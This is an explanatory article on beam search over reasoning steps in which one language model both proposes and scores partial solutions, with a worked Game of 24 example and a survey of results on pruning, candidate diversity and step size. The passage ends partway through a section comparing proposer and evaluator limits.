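# Beam search over reasoning steps with a language model as both proposer and evaluator

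## What it means to search over reasoning steps

Beam search over reasoning steps is a method for solving problems with a language model. The model writes several possible next steps towards a solution, then scores the resulting partial solutions. The search keeps only the few with the highest scores and repeats until it has complete answers. In the self-evaluated form of the method, a single model both proposes the steps and scores the results. Researchers introduced it in 2023 for puzzles and reasoning problems that models of the time often failed when they wrote straight through to an answer.

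### Writing one token at a time

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. The model therefore conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the user's words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). This loop never deletes a token, so even if the model writes "wait, that is wrong" and starts again, the wrong passage stays in the text it continues from.

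A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. Asked for the total price of three €4 tickets and a €5 programme, it might write "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 + 5 = 17", then the answer. Users first got models to write these chains by putting worked examples in the prompt. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers now train models to produce them by default.

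Later steps build on earlier results, so a mistake can carry forward. If each step is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and the model never repairs an error, a ten-step chain is correct about 60% of the time and a twenty-step chain about 36%. Real models do repair some errors, and only experiments can show how much damage one mistake does.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined where chains of reasoning went wrong in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which four given numbers must be combined by arithmetic to make 24. Around 60% of the chains that GPT-4 wrote had already failed after the first step. An opening as short as "4 + 9" could leave numbers that could not make 24, so no continuation would solve the puzzle.

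Newer models write much longer chains and often check their own work, but a bad first step can still lead them to a wrong answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and fed the rest back to the model as the first step of a new chain. In a second version, they also changed the correct number, wherever it still appeared, by 1 or by 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length, reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the intact text and 28.5% of the time from the altered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The altered text was close to a finished solution, which makes it more misleading than an ordinary mistake, so these drops probably overstate the effect of a typical early error.

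Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested errors closer to ordinary slips. They took chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases and mostly continued as if the bad step were not there. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, the rate was 40.9%. The two sets received different kinds of corruption, but the gap seems to come from difficulty, because when Jia and Mu planted numerical errors in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, 64.5% of them propagated. The DeepSeek model that Liao and colleagues tested followed planted errors less often than Gemma did, which Jia and Mu attribute to its training for reasoning.

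*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a comparison of seven kinds of interference with the chains of reasoning models, in which early interference did more harm than late interference. A method that examines several openings before committing to one therefore helps most on problems that are hard for the model, and least on problems where the model would have recovered from a bad opening anyway.

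### The parts of the search

Suppose a traveller is planning a journey by local bus from an inland village to a coastal town, and must arrive by 6 p.m. She has timetables and a notepad with room for two itineraries. For each itinerary, she looks up three buses that leave from where it ends, which gives her six longer itineraries. She estimates whether each one can still get her to the town by 6 p.m., keeps the best two and crosses out the other four. She then repeats the process from the new end points.

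| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Step, or thought | A coherent piece of reasoning, such as one equation or one paragraph, that the search treats as a single move | One bus ride |
| State, or partial solution | The problem together with the steps written so far | The task and the rides chosen so far |
| Proposer | The model in the role of suggesting next steps from a state | Looking up departures |
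| Evaluator | Whatever gives a state a score; in self-evaluated search, the same model | Estimating the chance of arriving by six |
| Candidates per state, *k* | The number of next steps proposed from each kept state | 3 |
| Beam width, *b* | The number of states kept after each round | 2 |
| Candidate pool, *n* | All the states compared in one round, normally *b* × *k* | 6 |
| Depth, *T* | The number of rounds of proposing, scoring and keeping | The number of rides |
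| Pruning | Dropping a state from the search | Crossing out an itinerary |
| Viable state | A partial solution from which a correct answer is still within reach | An itinerary that can still arrive by six |

A state after *i* steps is *s* = [*x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ], where *x* is the problem and each *z* is a step. The first round extends only one state, the problem with no steps, so its pool holds *k* candidates instead of *b* × *k*.

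The designer decides how much text counts as one step. As a rule of thumb, Yao and colleagues suggest that a step should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising candidates, but big enough for it to judge whether they help. A whole book is too much to write coherently in one go, and a single token is usually too little to judge.

Pruning limits how many itineraries the traveller has to compare. With three options at every point and no pruning, she would have 81 itineraries after four rides and 243 after five; with pruning, she never compares more than six at once. But pruning can also make the search fail irrecoverably. The only itinerary that arrives in time might begin with a bus further inland, to a market town with a fast service to the coast. If she crosses it out in the first round because it looks like a detour, plain beam search never returns to it, and she may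 spend the remaining rounds comparing two itineraries that both arrive too late, at eight. For the search to succeed, at least one viable state has to be among the *b* survivors of every round, but the order of the other states doesn't matter.

### Policy and value

Many papers call the proposer a policy and the evaluator a value function, terms that come from reinforcement learning. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the policy assigned a probability to each possible move, which let the search concentrate on plausible ones. The value function estimated the chance of winning from a given position, so the search did not have to follow every sequence of moves to the end of the game.

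For reasoning, the position becomes a state, the move becomes a step, and winning becomes reaching a correct answer. The policy π(*z* | *s*) gives the probability of writing step *z* from state *s*. An ideal value function *V*(*s*) would give the probability that the proposer, continuing from *s*, reaches a correct answer. This is a finer measure than viability, since a state can be viable even if the proposer would rarely find the solution it leads to.

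Searching over reasoning steps is in some ways simpler than searching over moves in Go. As Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, there is no opponent, and a step only adds text, so each step leads to exactly one next state. But many reasoning problems have no equivalent of Go's rules for deciding who has won. Wei and colleagues consider tree search most effective where final answers can be checked reliably, as they can in much of mathematics and programming.

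The evaluator also differs from those in earlier search programs. The designers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, programmed its rules for judging positions, while AlphaGo learned to judge them through training. Yao and colleagues proposed having the language model reason in words about a partial solution and turn its conclusion into a score. This needs no task-specific training, but the quality of the scores then depends on how well the model can assess its own work.

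### From tokens to steps

Beam search is much older than these models. Bruce Lowerre's speech recogniser Harpy used it in 1976, and it later became the usual way to generate output in machine translation. There, each candidate adds one token to the text so far, and its score is the probability of the resulting text.

A small invented case shows why keeping more than one candidate helps. Say a model gives the opening word "The" a probability of 0.6 and "A" a probability of 0.4. The likeliest word after "The" has probability 0.3, and the likeliest after "A" has 0.9. A program that always takes the likeliest next word starts with "The" and ends up with a two-word text of probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A beam of width 2 keeps both openings for another round and finds the better text, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, so the score of a text *y*₁ … *y*ₜ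 written in response to *x* is

score(*y*₁ … *y*ₜ) = Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁).

Beam search over reasoning steps has the same outline as beam search over tokens, but most of the details differ. A model's vocabulary is finite, and one pass through the network gives a probability for every token. There are too many possible equations or paragraphs to list, so the proposer has to generate a handful, and the evaluator never scores a good step that the proposer fails to generate.

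The evaluator's score estimates whether the reasoning is correct so far, or whether it can still lead to a solution. Text probability only measures how likely the model is to write something, and a wrong equation can be very likely. Some methods use both kinds of score. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) combines the probability of each step with the model's confidence that the step is correct. Yao and colleagues rank states by the model's judgement alone.

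Judging how promising a state is takes extra computation, because the model has to run again on a new prompt, often writing out some reasoning before its verdict. Token probabilities, by contrast, are already computed during generation. The judgement is also less reliable as a score. Token-level search can compute its target exactly, since that target is the probability the model itself assigns to a text. The promise of a state is something the evaluator can only estimate, and the search uses that fallible estimate to decide which states to discard in every round.

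### Neighbouring methods

Several other ways of spending extra computation on a problem resemble search over reasoning steps. Self-consistency samples many complete solutions independently and takes the most common answer. It doesn't score partial solutions, so a chain that goes wrong in its first line still runs to the end. The vote only works when separate solutions can arrive at the same answer, which rules out tasks like writing an essay. Best-of-N samples *N* complete solutions and returns the one a scorer rates highest, so it selects only once, after the model has written all of them.

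Depth-first search follows the most promising state until it reaches an answer or the evaluator rejects it, then backs up to the previous state and tries another branch. Plain beam search cannot go back in this way. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search for computer Go, and AlphaGo later made it famous. It repeatedly goes down the tree, tries out continuations, and uses the results to update its estimate for every state along the path. Its selection rule favours branches with good results or few visits, so one low score early on need not rule out a branch. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule in full.

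Search guided by a process reward model can run the same loop as self-evaluated beam search, but its evaluator is a separate model trained to score individual reasoning steps. Liao and colleagues used such a model to grade 64 openings to each problem, had the reasoning model finish only the best ones, and took a majority vote. This cut inference computation by up to 70% without loss of accuracy. The result is good evidence that early pruning can work, but because the scorer was trained specifically for grading, it may not hold for a model that grades its own openings.

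### Where the idea came from

The idea of reasoning as search dates back to the beginnings of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began describing problem solving as a search through a "problem space". This is a tree whose nodes are partial solutions and whose branches are the operations that change one into another. The tree is far too large to explore in full, so the solver relies on heuristics, rules of thumb about which branch to try. For decades, someone had to write the heuristics for each new kind of problem or train a program to learn them.

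Two papers from May 2023 used a general language model for this purpose instead. Xie and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, two prompts, one to generate the next step and one with a multiple-choice question about whether the step was correct. On GSM8K, Codex solved 72.0% of problems with a single chain of reasoning written as a short program, and their search raised this to 80.2%. Yao and colleagues explicitly took Newell and Simon's work as their starting point. With a beam width of 5, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 4% when it wrote one chain of thought per puzzle. They called their procedure breadth-first search, the textbook name for exploring a tree level by level, but it is a beam search because it keeps only the *b* best states at each level.

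## The search loop, step by step, on one arithmetic puzzle

The breadth-first algorithm that Yao and colleagues introduced takes a problem *x*, a beam width *b*, a number of candidates per state *k* and a depth *T*, and returns one answer. In plain pseudocode:

```
1  kept = { the problem x, with no steps }
2  repeat T times:
3      pool = every state in kept, extended by each of k proposed steps
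4      scores = the evaluator's score for each state in pool
5      kept = the b states in pool with the highest scores
6  best = the state in kept with the highest score
7  return the answer the model writes from best
```

| Line | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1: start | The problem | A set containing one state |
| 3: expand | Up to *b* states | Up to *b* × *k* states, each one step longer |
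| 4: score | The pool | One number for each state |
| 5: keep | The pool and its scores | The *b* best states |
| 6 and 7: output | The survivors of the last round | One answer |

In the paper, line 5 selects, from all possible sets of *b* states, the set *S* ⊂ *S*′ₜ with the largest total score Σ *V*ₜ(*s*), where *S*′ₜ is the pool in round *t* and *V*ₜ(*s*) is the score of state *s*. The program only has to sort the pool to find this set, because the *b* highest-scoring states always have the largest total.

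The language model carries out lines 3, 4 and 7, and an ordinary program carries out the rest. The model retains nothing between calls, as Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, so each prompt has to include all the relevant information about the state.

### The puzzle and the prompts

The puzzle uses the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step combines two of the remaining numbers in one equation, so three steps turn four numbers into one, and *T* is 3. For instance, after 13 − 9 = 4, the numbers left are 4, 4 and 10.

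*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) counts 48 possible first moves in a Game of 24 puzzle, then 24 second moves and 8 third moves, treating 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 as different. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), the full tree for a puzzle had 3,698 states on average. By comparison, a search with *b* = 5 and eight proposals per state scores at most 8 + 40 + 40 = 88 candidates.

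*Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a walkthrough on Hugging Face, reproduces the prompts that Yao and colleagues released. The proposal prompt shown there gives one example, the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14 with eight possible next moves, and then lists the numbers left in the current state. It doesn't specify how many moves to propose, so in this task *k* varies from call to call.

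The scoring prompt also contains only the remaining numbers. The model tries a few combinations and ends with the label "sure", "likely" (the paper's "maybe") or "impossible". The program collects three labels per candidate, converts each "sure" to 20, each "likely" to 1 and each "impossible" to 0.001, and adds them up, so the highest possible score is 60.

"Maybe" is a loose label. The prompt's two examples of it are 5, 7 and 8, which cannot make 24, and 5, 6 and 6, which can (5 × 6 − 6 = 24). Both carry the comment that the numbers are "within a reasonable range".

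### A run with a beam of two

Suppose *b* is 2 and the model proposes six first moves. The list and all the verdicts in this run are invented for illustration. The last column gives the true position, which is not available to the search.

| First move | Numbers left | Three verdicts | Score | Can still make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | Yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | sure, impossible, impossible | 20.002 | No |
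| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | No |

The program keeps the first two rows and drops the other four.

In the second round the model proposes moves from both survivors. From 4, 4 and 10 it lists 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and the evaluator returns "sure" three times. From 5, 10 and 13 it can only produce dead ends, such as 13 − 10 = 3, which leaves 3 and 5. All the remaining candidates score 0.003, so the search picks one of them arbitrarily for second place.

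The third round produces 4 × 6 = 24. The model then combines the three equations into a single expression, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The released program does this in a fourth round with its own prompts, and the evaluator checks that the expression equals 24 and uses each number once. The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 is one of the worked examples in those prompts, so it illustrates the mechanism but would be a poor test of the model.

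### What the wrong verdict does

The numbers 5, 10 and 13 cannot make 24, but one of the model's three verdicts on them was "sure". Perhaps the model added them up and wrote 24 instead of 28. Because a "sure" is worth twenty times as much as a "maybe", this one error outweighed two correct verdicts of "impossible". As a result, 5, 10 and 13 took a place that would have gone to one of two viable states tied on 3 points, (6, 9, 13) and (3, 4, 9).

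The search could still succeed after this mistake because the beam also kept 4, 4, 10, but half of the beam was now useless. Suppose the model had overlooked (10 − 4) × 4 and given 4, 4, 10 three verdicts of "maybe". The bad state would then have ranked first, with the three viable states tied behind it. A beam of 2 would still have kept one of them, but a beam of 1 would have kept only 5, 10, 13, and the search would have failed however good the later evaluations were.

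A fourth good opening, 9 + 10 = 19, leaves 4, 13 and 19 and leads to (19 − 13) × 4. The model did not propose it in this run, and it might not have survived scoring if it had. The scoring prompt leads the model to dismiss sets of numbers that are "all too big", a rule of thumb that goes wrong on states like 4, 13, 19. The search can lose a good state either because the model wrongly scores it "impossible" or because a bad state wrongly scored "sure" takes its place.

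### The loop at its extremes

With *b* = 1, the search is greedy. At each step, the model proposes several moves, and the program keeps the one with the highest score and discards the rest. If *k* is also 1, the evaluator has no alternatives to compare, and the loop produces an ordinary chain of thought one step at a time.

If each step is a complete solution, the loop runs once, and setting *k* = *N* and *b* = 1 makes it best-of-N. If the beam is wide enough to hold the whole pool, the search prunes nothing and explores every step the model proposes. That would be feasible for the Game of 24, but usually not for longer problems.

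### The results with GPT-4

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from 4nums.com, which sorts them by how long people need to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on puzzles 901 to 1,000. According to a copy of the puzzle set on Hugging Face, people solve 80 to 90% of the puzzles in this range, typically in 10 to 15 seconds. An answer counted as correct if it was a valid expression that equalled 24 and used each given number exactly once.

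| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer with up to 10 rounds of correction | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Search with *b* = 1 | 45% |
| Search with *b* = 5 | 74% |

The two "best of 100" rows count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts was correct. This is equivalent to using a perfect checker, so 49% is the most that best-of-N could have achieved with those 100 chains and any scorer. The correction method also used outside feedback from the program on whether the model's last answer was right. The search relied on GPT-4's own verdicts, yet it solved more puzzles than the best of 100 chains at *b* = 5 and slightly fewer at *b* = 1. These comparisons do not control for how much text each method generates.

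Self-consistency did badly because correct answers were rare among the 100 chains for each puzzle. At least one chain was correct for about half of the puzzles, but the most common answer was correct for only 9%. In roughly 40 puzzles out of 100, then, the model found a solution that the vote did not select. The same solution can also be written in several ways, such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), which may have split the vote further.

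Replacing a single chain with a search that kept only one partial solution at each step (*b* = 1) added 41 percentage points, which was most of the improvement. Widening the beam to 5 added another 29. With only 100 puzzles, each of the two search results has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gain.

The large gain at *b* = 1 probably depends heavily on the choice of puzzle. When three numbers are left, a model that checks whether they can make 24 may find the rest of the solution while doing so. For example, if 4, 4 and 10 are left, the equation (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 justifies a rating of "sure" and also completes the solution. An evaluator that judges the first paragraph of a long proof can't look nearly as far ahead.

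Yao and colleagues also recorded where each attempt failed. They counted a chain as failed at the first step that was invalid or made 24 unreachable, and a beam as failed when this was true of all *b* states. Roughly 60% of single chains failed at the first step, leaving 40% still viable. Only 4% of chains ended in a correct answer, so about nine in ten of the viable ones must have failed later. If the later steps had stayed as unreliable, a perfect first step would have raised the success rate only to about 10%, so the search needs to choose well in every round.

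### Why keep more than one state

If the scores were perfect, the search would not need a wide beam. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) proves this for a model of search in which the program can return to any earlier state and draw another random step from it. A state's score in this model is the expected number of further draws an optimal search needs to reach the solution. If the program has this exact number for every state, the best possible method keeps just one state. It draws steps from that state until it gets a better one, then moves there and repeats the process.

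This differs from beam search with *b* = 1, which has to move to one of its *k* candidates even if all of them are bad. Staying put and trying again can save a lot of work. Suppose a problem has ten steps, each proposed step is right half the time, and no later step can fix a wrong one. A search that recognises wrong steps and retries needs 20 proposed steps on average, while a complete chain written without any checking has a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding.

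Real evaluators only provide estimates, and repeating an evaluation reduces only some kinds of error. Azarmehr and colleagues give a method that remains efficient when each evaluation contains fresh random noise, because the program can evaluate a state repeatedly and average out the errors. They also show that no such guarantee holds when an adversary chooses the errors, even if each estimate is off by only a small percentage. Likewise, taking three verdicts per candidate in the Game of 24 helps against occasional addition mistakes, but not if the model judges 4, 13, 19 to be too big every time.

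Azarmehr and colleagues also tested a version of their method that uses estimated values. It solved 81% of Game of 24 puzzles, compared with the 74% that Yao and colleagues reported, and used about a fifth fewer tokens. The 81% is the better of two runs, so it is weak evidence that the method is more accurate. Still, the result suggests that there are ways to cope with imperfect scores besides a wide beam.

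### Which classical guarantees are missing

Researchers have proved that some classical search algorithms always find a solution if one exists (completeness) or always find the best one (optimality). Sharon compares the parts of Tree of Thoughts with those of a classical search program. The proposer replaces the successor function, which lists the moves available from a state, and the evaluator replaces the heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal.

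Breadth-first search is complete as long as each state has a finite number of moves, because it tries them all. Beam search is not complete, because it prunes states, however it scores them. A language model used as the proposer also lists only some of the available moves, and it may list different ones if given the same prompt again, whereas most proofs of completeness assume that a state always has the same successors. So a puzzle may have a solution even if the search fails, and a second run might find it.

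Whether a search is guaranteed to find the best solution usually depends on its heuristic. A*, a classical algorithm, ranks states by the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost. It finds the lowest-cost solution if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. A language model's evaluation estimates the chance of success instead. A program can convert a probability *p* into a cost by taking −log *p*, but the way the model produces its evaluations doesn't ensure that the result is admissible.

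For the Game of 24, the loss of completeness matters, but this second loss hardly does. Every solution takes three steps, so none is shorter than another. All the states in a round also have the same number of steps, so adding that number to their scores would not change the ranking.

Classical programs also save work by recognising when two routes lead to the same position. In the puzzle, 13 − 9 = 4 followed by 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and so do the same moves in the opposite order. The two states are written differently, so one position can take up two places in a beam of 5. A program could catch this by comparing the numbers left, but Sharon describes reliably detecting duplicates in free-text reasoning as an open problem.

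Calculating the heuristic instead of asking a language model for it can recover some of the guarantees. A short program can try every way of combining three numbers to determine whether they can make 24. With that check, even a beam of 1 would succeed whenever the model proposed a viable move in each round. None of the implementations in Sharon's survey calculates its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem, although several use a program to check the final answer. In the Game of 24, a program that could score every state perfectly could also solve the puzzle by itself. A language model's judgement is more useful on problems for which nobody can write such a program, but its errors are also harder to detect there.

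## How the model proposes next steps

In every round, the search needs *k* possible next steps from each kept state. The program can send the model the same prompt *k* times and take one step from each reply, or it can request a list of different steps in a single prompt. Yao and colleagues used both methods. The choice affects how many distinct candidates the evaluator can choose from.

### Sampling and listing

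With independent sampling, two runs from the same state can produce different steps because the program draws tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. At temperature τ, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06. At temperatures close to 0, every run produces practically the same text. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.7.

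When the model writes a list, each entry depends on the entries before it. If "~" means "drawn from", the *j*-th candidate is

- sampling: *z*⁽ʲ⁾ ~ π(*z* | *s*)
- listing: *z*⁽ʲ⁾ ~ π(*z* | *s*, *z*⁽¹⁾, …, *z*⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Suppose a model playing the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13 proposes 13 − 9 = 4 as its first step with a probability of 0.6. Five independent samples will contain that step three times on average, leaving only two for other steps, while a list should contain it once. Sampled paragraphs are much less likely to be identical, so Yao and colleagues recommend sampling when a step is long and listing when it is a word or a line. They sampled five separate plans for a creative writing task and used a list for the Game of 24. For crosswords they combined the methods by giving GPT-4 the same list prompt five times at each state and merging the answers.

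Token-level beam search can also supply the candidates by returning several highly probable continuations instead of random ones. In *Stepwise Informativeness Search for Efficient and Effective LLM Reasoning* (2025), it did slightly better than temperature sampling.

Speed may also affect the choice. Separate samples can run at the same time on parallel hardware. A list takes only one call, and a reasoning model can think once for the whole list, but the model writes the entries one after another, and the text grows with each.

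### How often candidates repeat

Two candidates can differ in wording and still make the same move. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (Lee, Park et al., 2025) measured how often this happens. Llama-3-8B-Instruct sampled four next steps at each state, each phrased as a sub-question, and a smaller model grouped those with the same meaning. On GSM8K, the four samples contained an average of 2.3 different steps in the first round and 1.8 in the fourth. On a set of school science questions, the average was 3.0 in the first round and below 1.6 in the fourth. The paper used Monte Carlo tree search, but a beam search that sampled its candidates from the same prompt would get the same kind of repetition.

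In *EquivPruner*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to spot equivalent steps and removed the duplicates from a tree search guided by a process reward model. On GSM8K, removing the duplicates cut the tokens used by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by 48%, and accuracy stayed at about 96.5%.

Asking the model for different steps doesn't always make its proposals more varied. Sharon warns that a model trained to follow instructions may fill a list with a few likely paths and produce less variety than independent sampling. When Lee and colleagues changed their prompt to request a sub-question with a different meaning from those already proposed, the number of different steps in the first round on GSM8K fell from 2.3 to 1.4, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.2%.

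Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, got better results with the newer Qwen3 models, though they tested complete GSM8K solutions rather than single steps. With Qwen3-8B, 35% of the arithmetic steps in a set of solutions were unique when the solutions were sampled independently, 64% when the model wrote a list of solutions, and 80% when it wrote one solution at a time with the earlier ones in its prompt. Accuracy was 90 or 91% with all three methods. The lists were shorter than the sets of samples, which by itself raises the share of unique steps, but this doesn't explain the 80%. Other models lost accuracy. Qwen3-14B dropped from 94% to 73% when it wrote solutions one at a time, and a 4B model trained for long reasoning dropped from 89% to 73% when it wrote lists. Part of the loss may come from answers the program couldn't extract.

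The most recent evidence comes from *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on open-ended tasks such as chat and fiction. Simply asking a model for a list often gave more variety than the specialised methods in the comparison, once the list length was tuned. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, independent samples from more capable models tended to be more alike, at least on chat and image prompts. After a certain number of list entries, models began to repeat themselves or write poor ones, and lists worked less well for stories than for short answers.

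Their own method has the model list short options for one decision at a time, such as the setting of a story, and a random number generator picks one. A search with paragraph-long steps could also have the model list short ideas, then write out one step from each. Nobody in these studies tested that on reasoning problems. Still, the results together suggest that how well listing works depends on how well a model follows an instruction to make its options different, which would explain why listing failed with an 8B model from 2024 and does well with the models of 2026.

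### How much text makes one step

As a rule of thumb, a step should be small enough for the model to propose varied candidates and big enough for it to judge, so step size differs widely between tasks. Yao and colleagues used one word or phrase in crosswords, one equation in the Game of 24, and a paragraph-long plan in creative writing. On GSM8K, they used only two steps, a strategy and then a full solution, and GPT-4 solved 90 of 100 problems, compared with 86 with an ordinary chain of thought.

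A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a solution has three equations, the evaluator never makes a mistake, and the model rewrites a rejected step until it is right. The averages depend on how often the model gets an equation right:

| Chance that an equation is right | Size of a step | Equations written | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One equation | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Three equations | 24 | 8 |
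| 0.9 | One equation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | Three equations | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Small steps greatly reduce the amount of text the model has to generate when it is often wrong, because one bad equation doesn't cause two others to be discarded with it. If the model is usually right, large steps add little extra text and avoid more than half of the evaluations.

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats the amount of text between checks as an adjustable setting, with beam search at one end and best-of-N at the other. As the gap between checks grows, the expected number of attempts grows exponentially. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) puts the opposite cost into a formula. With a budget *C*, the number of candidate solutions is

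*N*(*g*) = *C* / (*C*gen + *c*₀ + *c*₁*g*),

where *C*gen is the cost of writing one solution, *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of checking, and *g* runs from 0 (check only the finished solution) to 1 (check every step). More frequent checks leave money for fewer candidates. Both works have a verifier in mind, but the same trade-off applies when a model checks its own steps.

The program needs a rule for where a step ends. Usually it stops generation when the model writes a chosen string. A line break suits short equations, and a full stop suits prose, though full stops also occur in decimals and abbreviations. *ConfSpec* (2026) uses a blank line, on the grounds that modern reasoning models already lay out their long chains that way. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) also uses a blank line. Its beam search samples four candidates per state at a temperature of 0.6 and runs for at most 20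 steps, with a process reward model as the evaluator. *MITS* (2025) has the model begin each step with the word "Step" and varies the number of candidates from state to state.

Ending each step after a fixed number of tokens makes the compute per round predictable, but it can cut an equation in half, so the evaluator has to score a fragment. Ending each step at a blank line can produce a full argument from one model and a single formula from another.

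### Valid steps and viable steps

A step is valid if it obeys the rules of the problem, and viable if it can still lead to a solution. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The step 13 − 9 = 5 is invalid because the arithmetic is wrong. The step 4 + 9 = 13 is valid but not viable, because it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. The step 13 − 9 = 4 is both valid and viable, because it leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24.

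A simple program can often check whether a move is valid, but checking whether it is viable may require solving the rest of the problem. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, some small models struggled to write valid moves. For example, they listed remaining numbers that did not match the equation. A filter that removed obviously invalid moves before scoring saved computation and raised the success rate somewhat.

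*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) reports the effect of a similar filter on beam search with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The tasks included packing a knapsack and assigning people to roles, and programs checked the steps and scored the finished solutions. The search also merged differently worded steps that made the same move. With both the filter and merging, 53% of finished solutions obeyed all the constraints and 7.8% were the best possible. Without the filter, these figures fell to 10% and 2.0%, even though the prompt stated the constraints. Much of the search budget went to extending partial solutions that already broke the rules.

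### The chance of proposing a viable step

Suppose each candidate from a viable state has probability *p* of being viable, independently of the others. All *k* candidates miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of getting at least one viable candidate is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| *p* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 27% | 41% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
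| 0.50 | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.6% |

A value of 0.25 is somewhat high for the Game of 24. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* tested three models as proposers, and for each one, fewer than a quarter of the candidates in the first two rounds were distinct viable moves. In the third round, with only two numbers left to combine, the share was above 78% even for the smallest model.

Astorga and colleagues used the formula in reverse. They calculated the chance of success per unit of budget from how often a search with a given budget found a near-optimal solution. The chance was about 1 in 13 with both the filter and the merging of duplicates, 1 in 53 with merging alone, and 1 in 83 with neither.

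The formula is exact for independent samples from a single state if *p* is the true probability for that state. Usually, though, *p* is an average over many states, and the formula then overestimates coverage. Suppose the model proposes a viable step half the time on half of the problems, but never on the other half, where its candidates are correlated because they share the same misreading of the problem. The average *p* is 0.25. With three candidates, the real coverage is 44%, while the formula gives 58%. With eight, it is 50%, while the formula gives 90%. No value of *k* can raise coverage above 50%.

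*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, the more similar the continuations from a state were, the fewer different final answers they reached (rank correlation of about −0.5). When the candidates for a step were nearly all alike, using more compute on that step hardly improved accuracy.

Avoiding duplicates only partly fixes this. If 12 of 48 possible moves are viable, eight different moves picked at random include a viable one 92% of the time, hardly better than the 90% for eight independent picks. The gain is larger when the model gives most of its probability to one wrong move. But eight different moves don't help if they all rest on the same misunderstanding of the problem.

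### Better proposals or better judgements

*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* tests which role limits the search by replacing one role at a time with an oracle, a program that knows the solutions and makes mistakes at a chosen rate. In the tests of proposers, the oracle acted as the evaluator and picked viable steps with an accuracy between 20% and 100%. In the tests of evaluators, it acted as the proposer and supplied ten candidates per state in the Game of 24, each viable with a probability between 20% and 80%.

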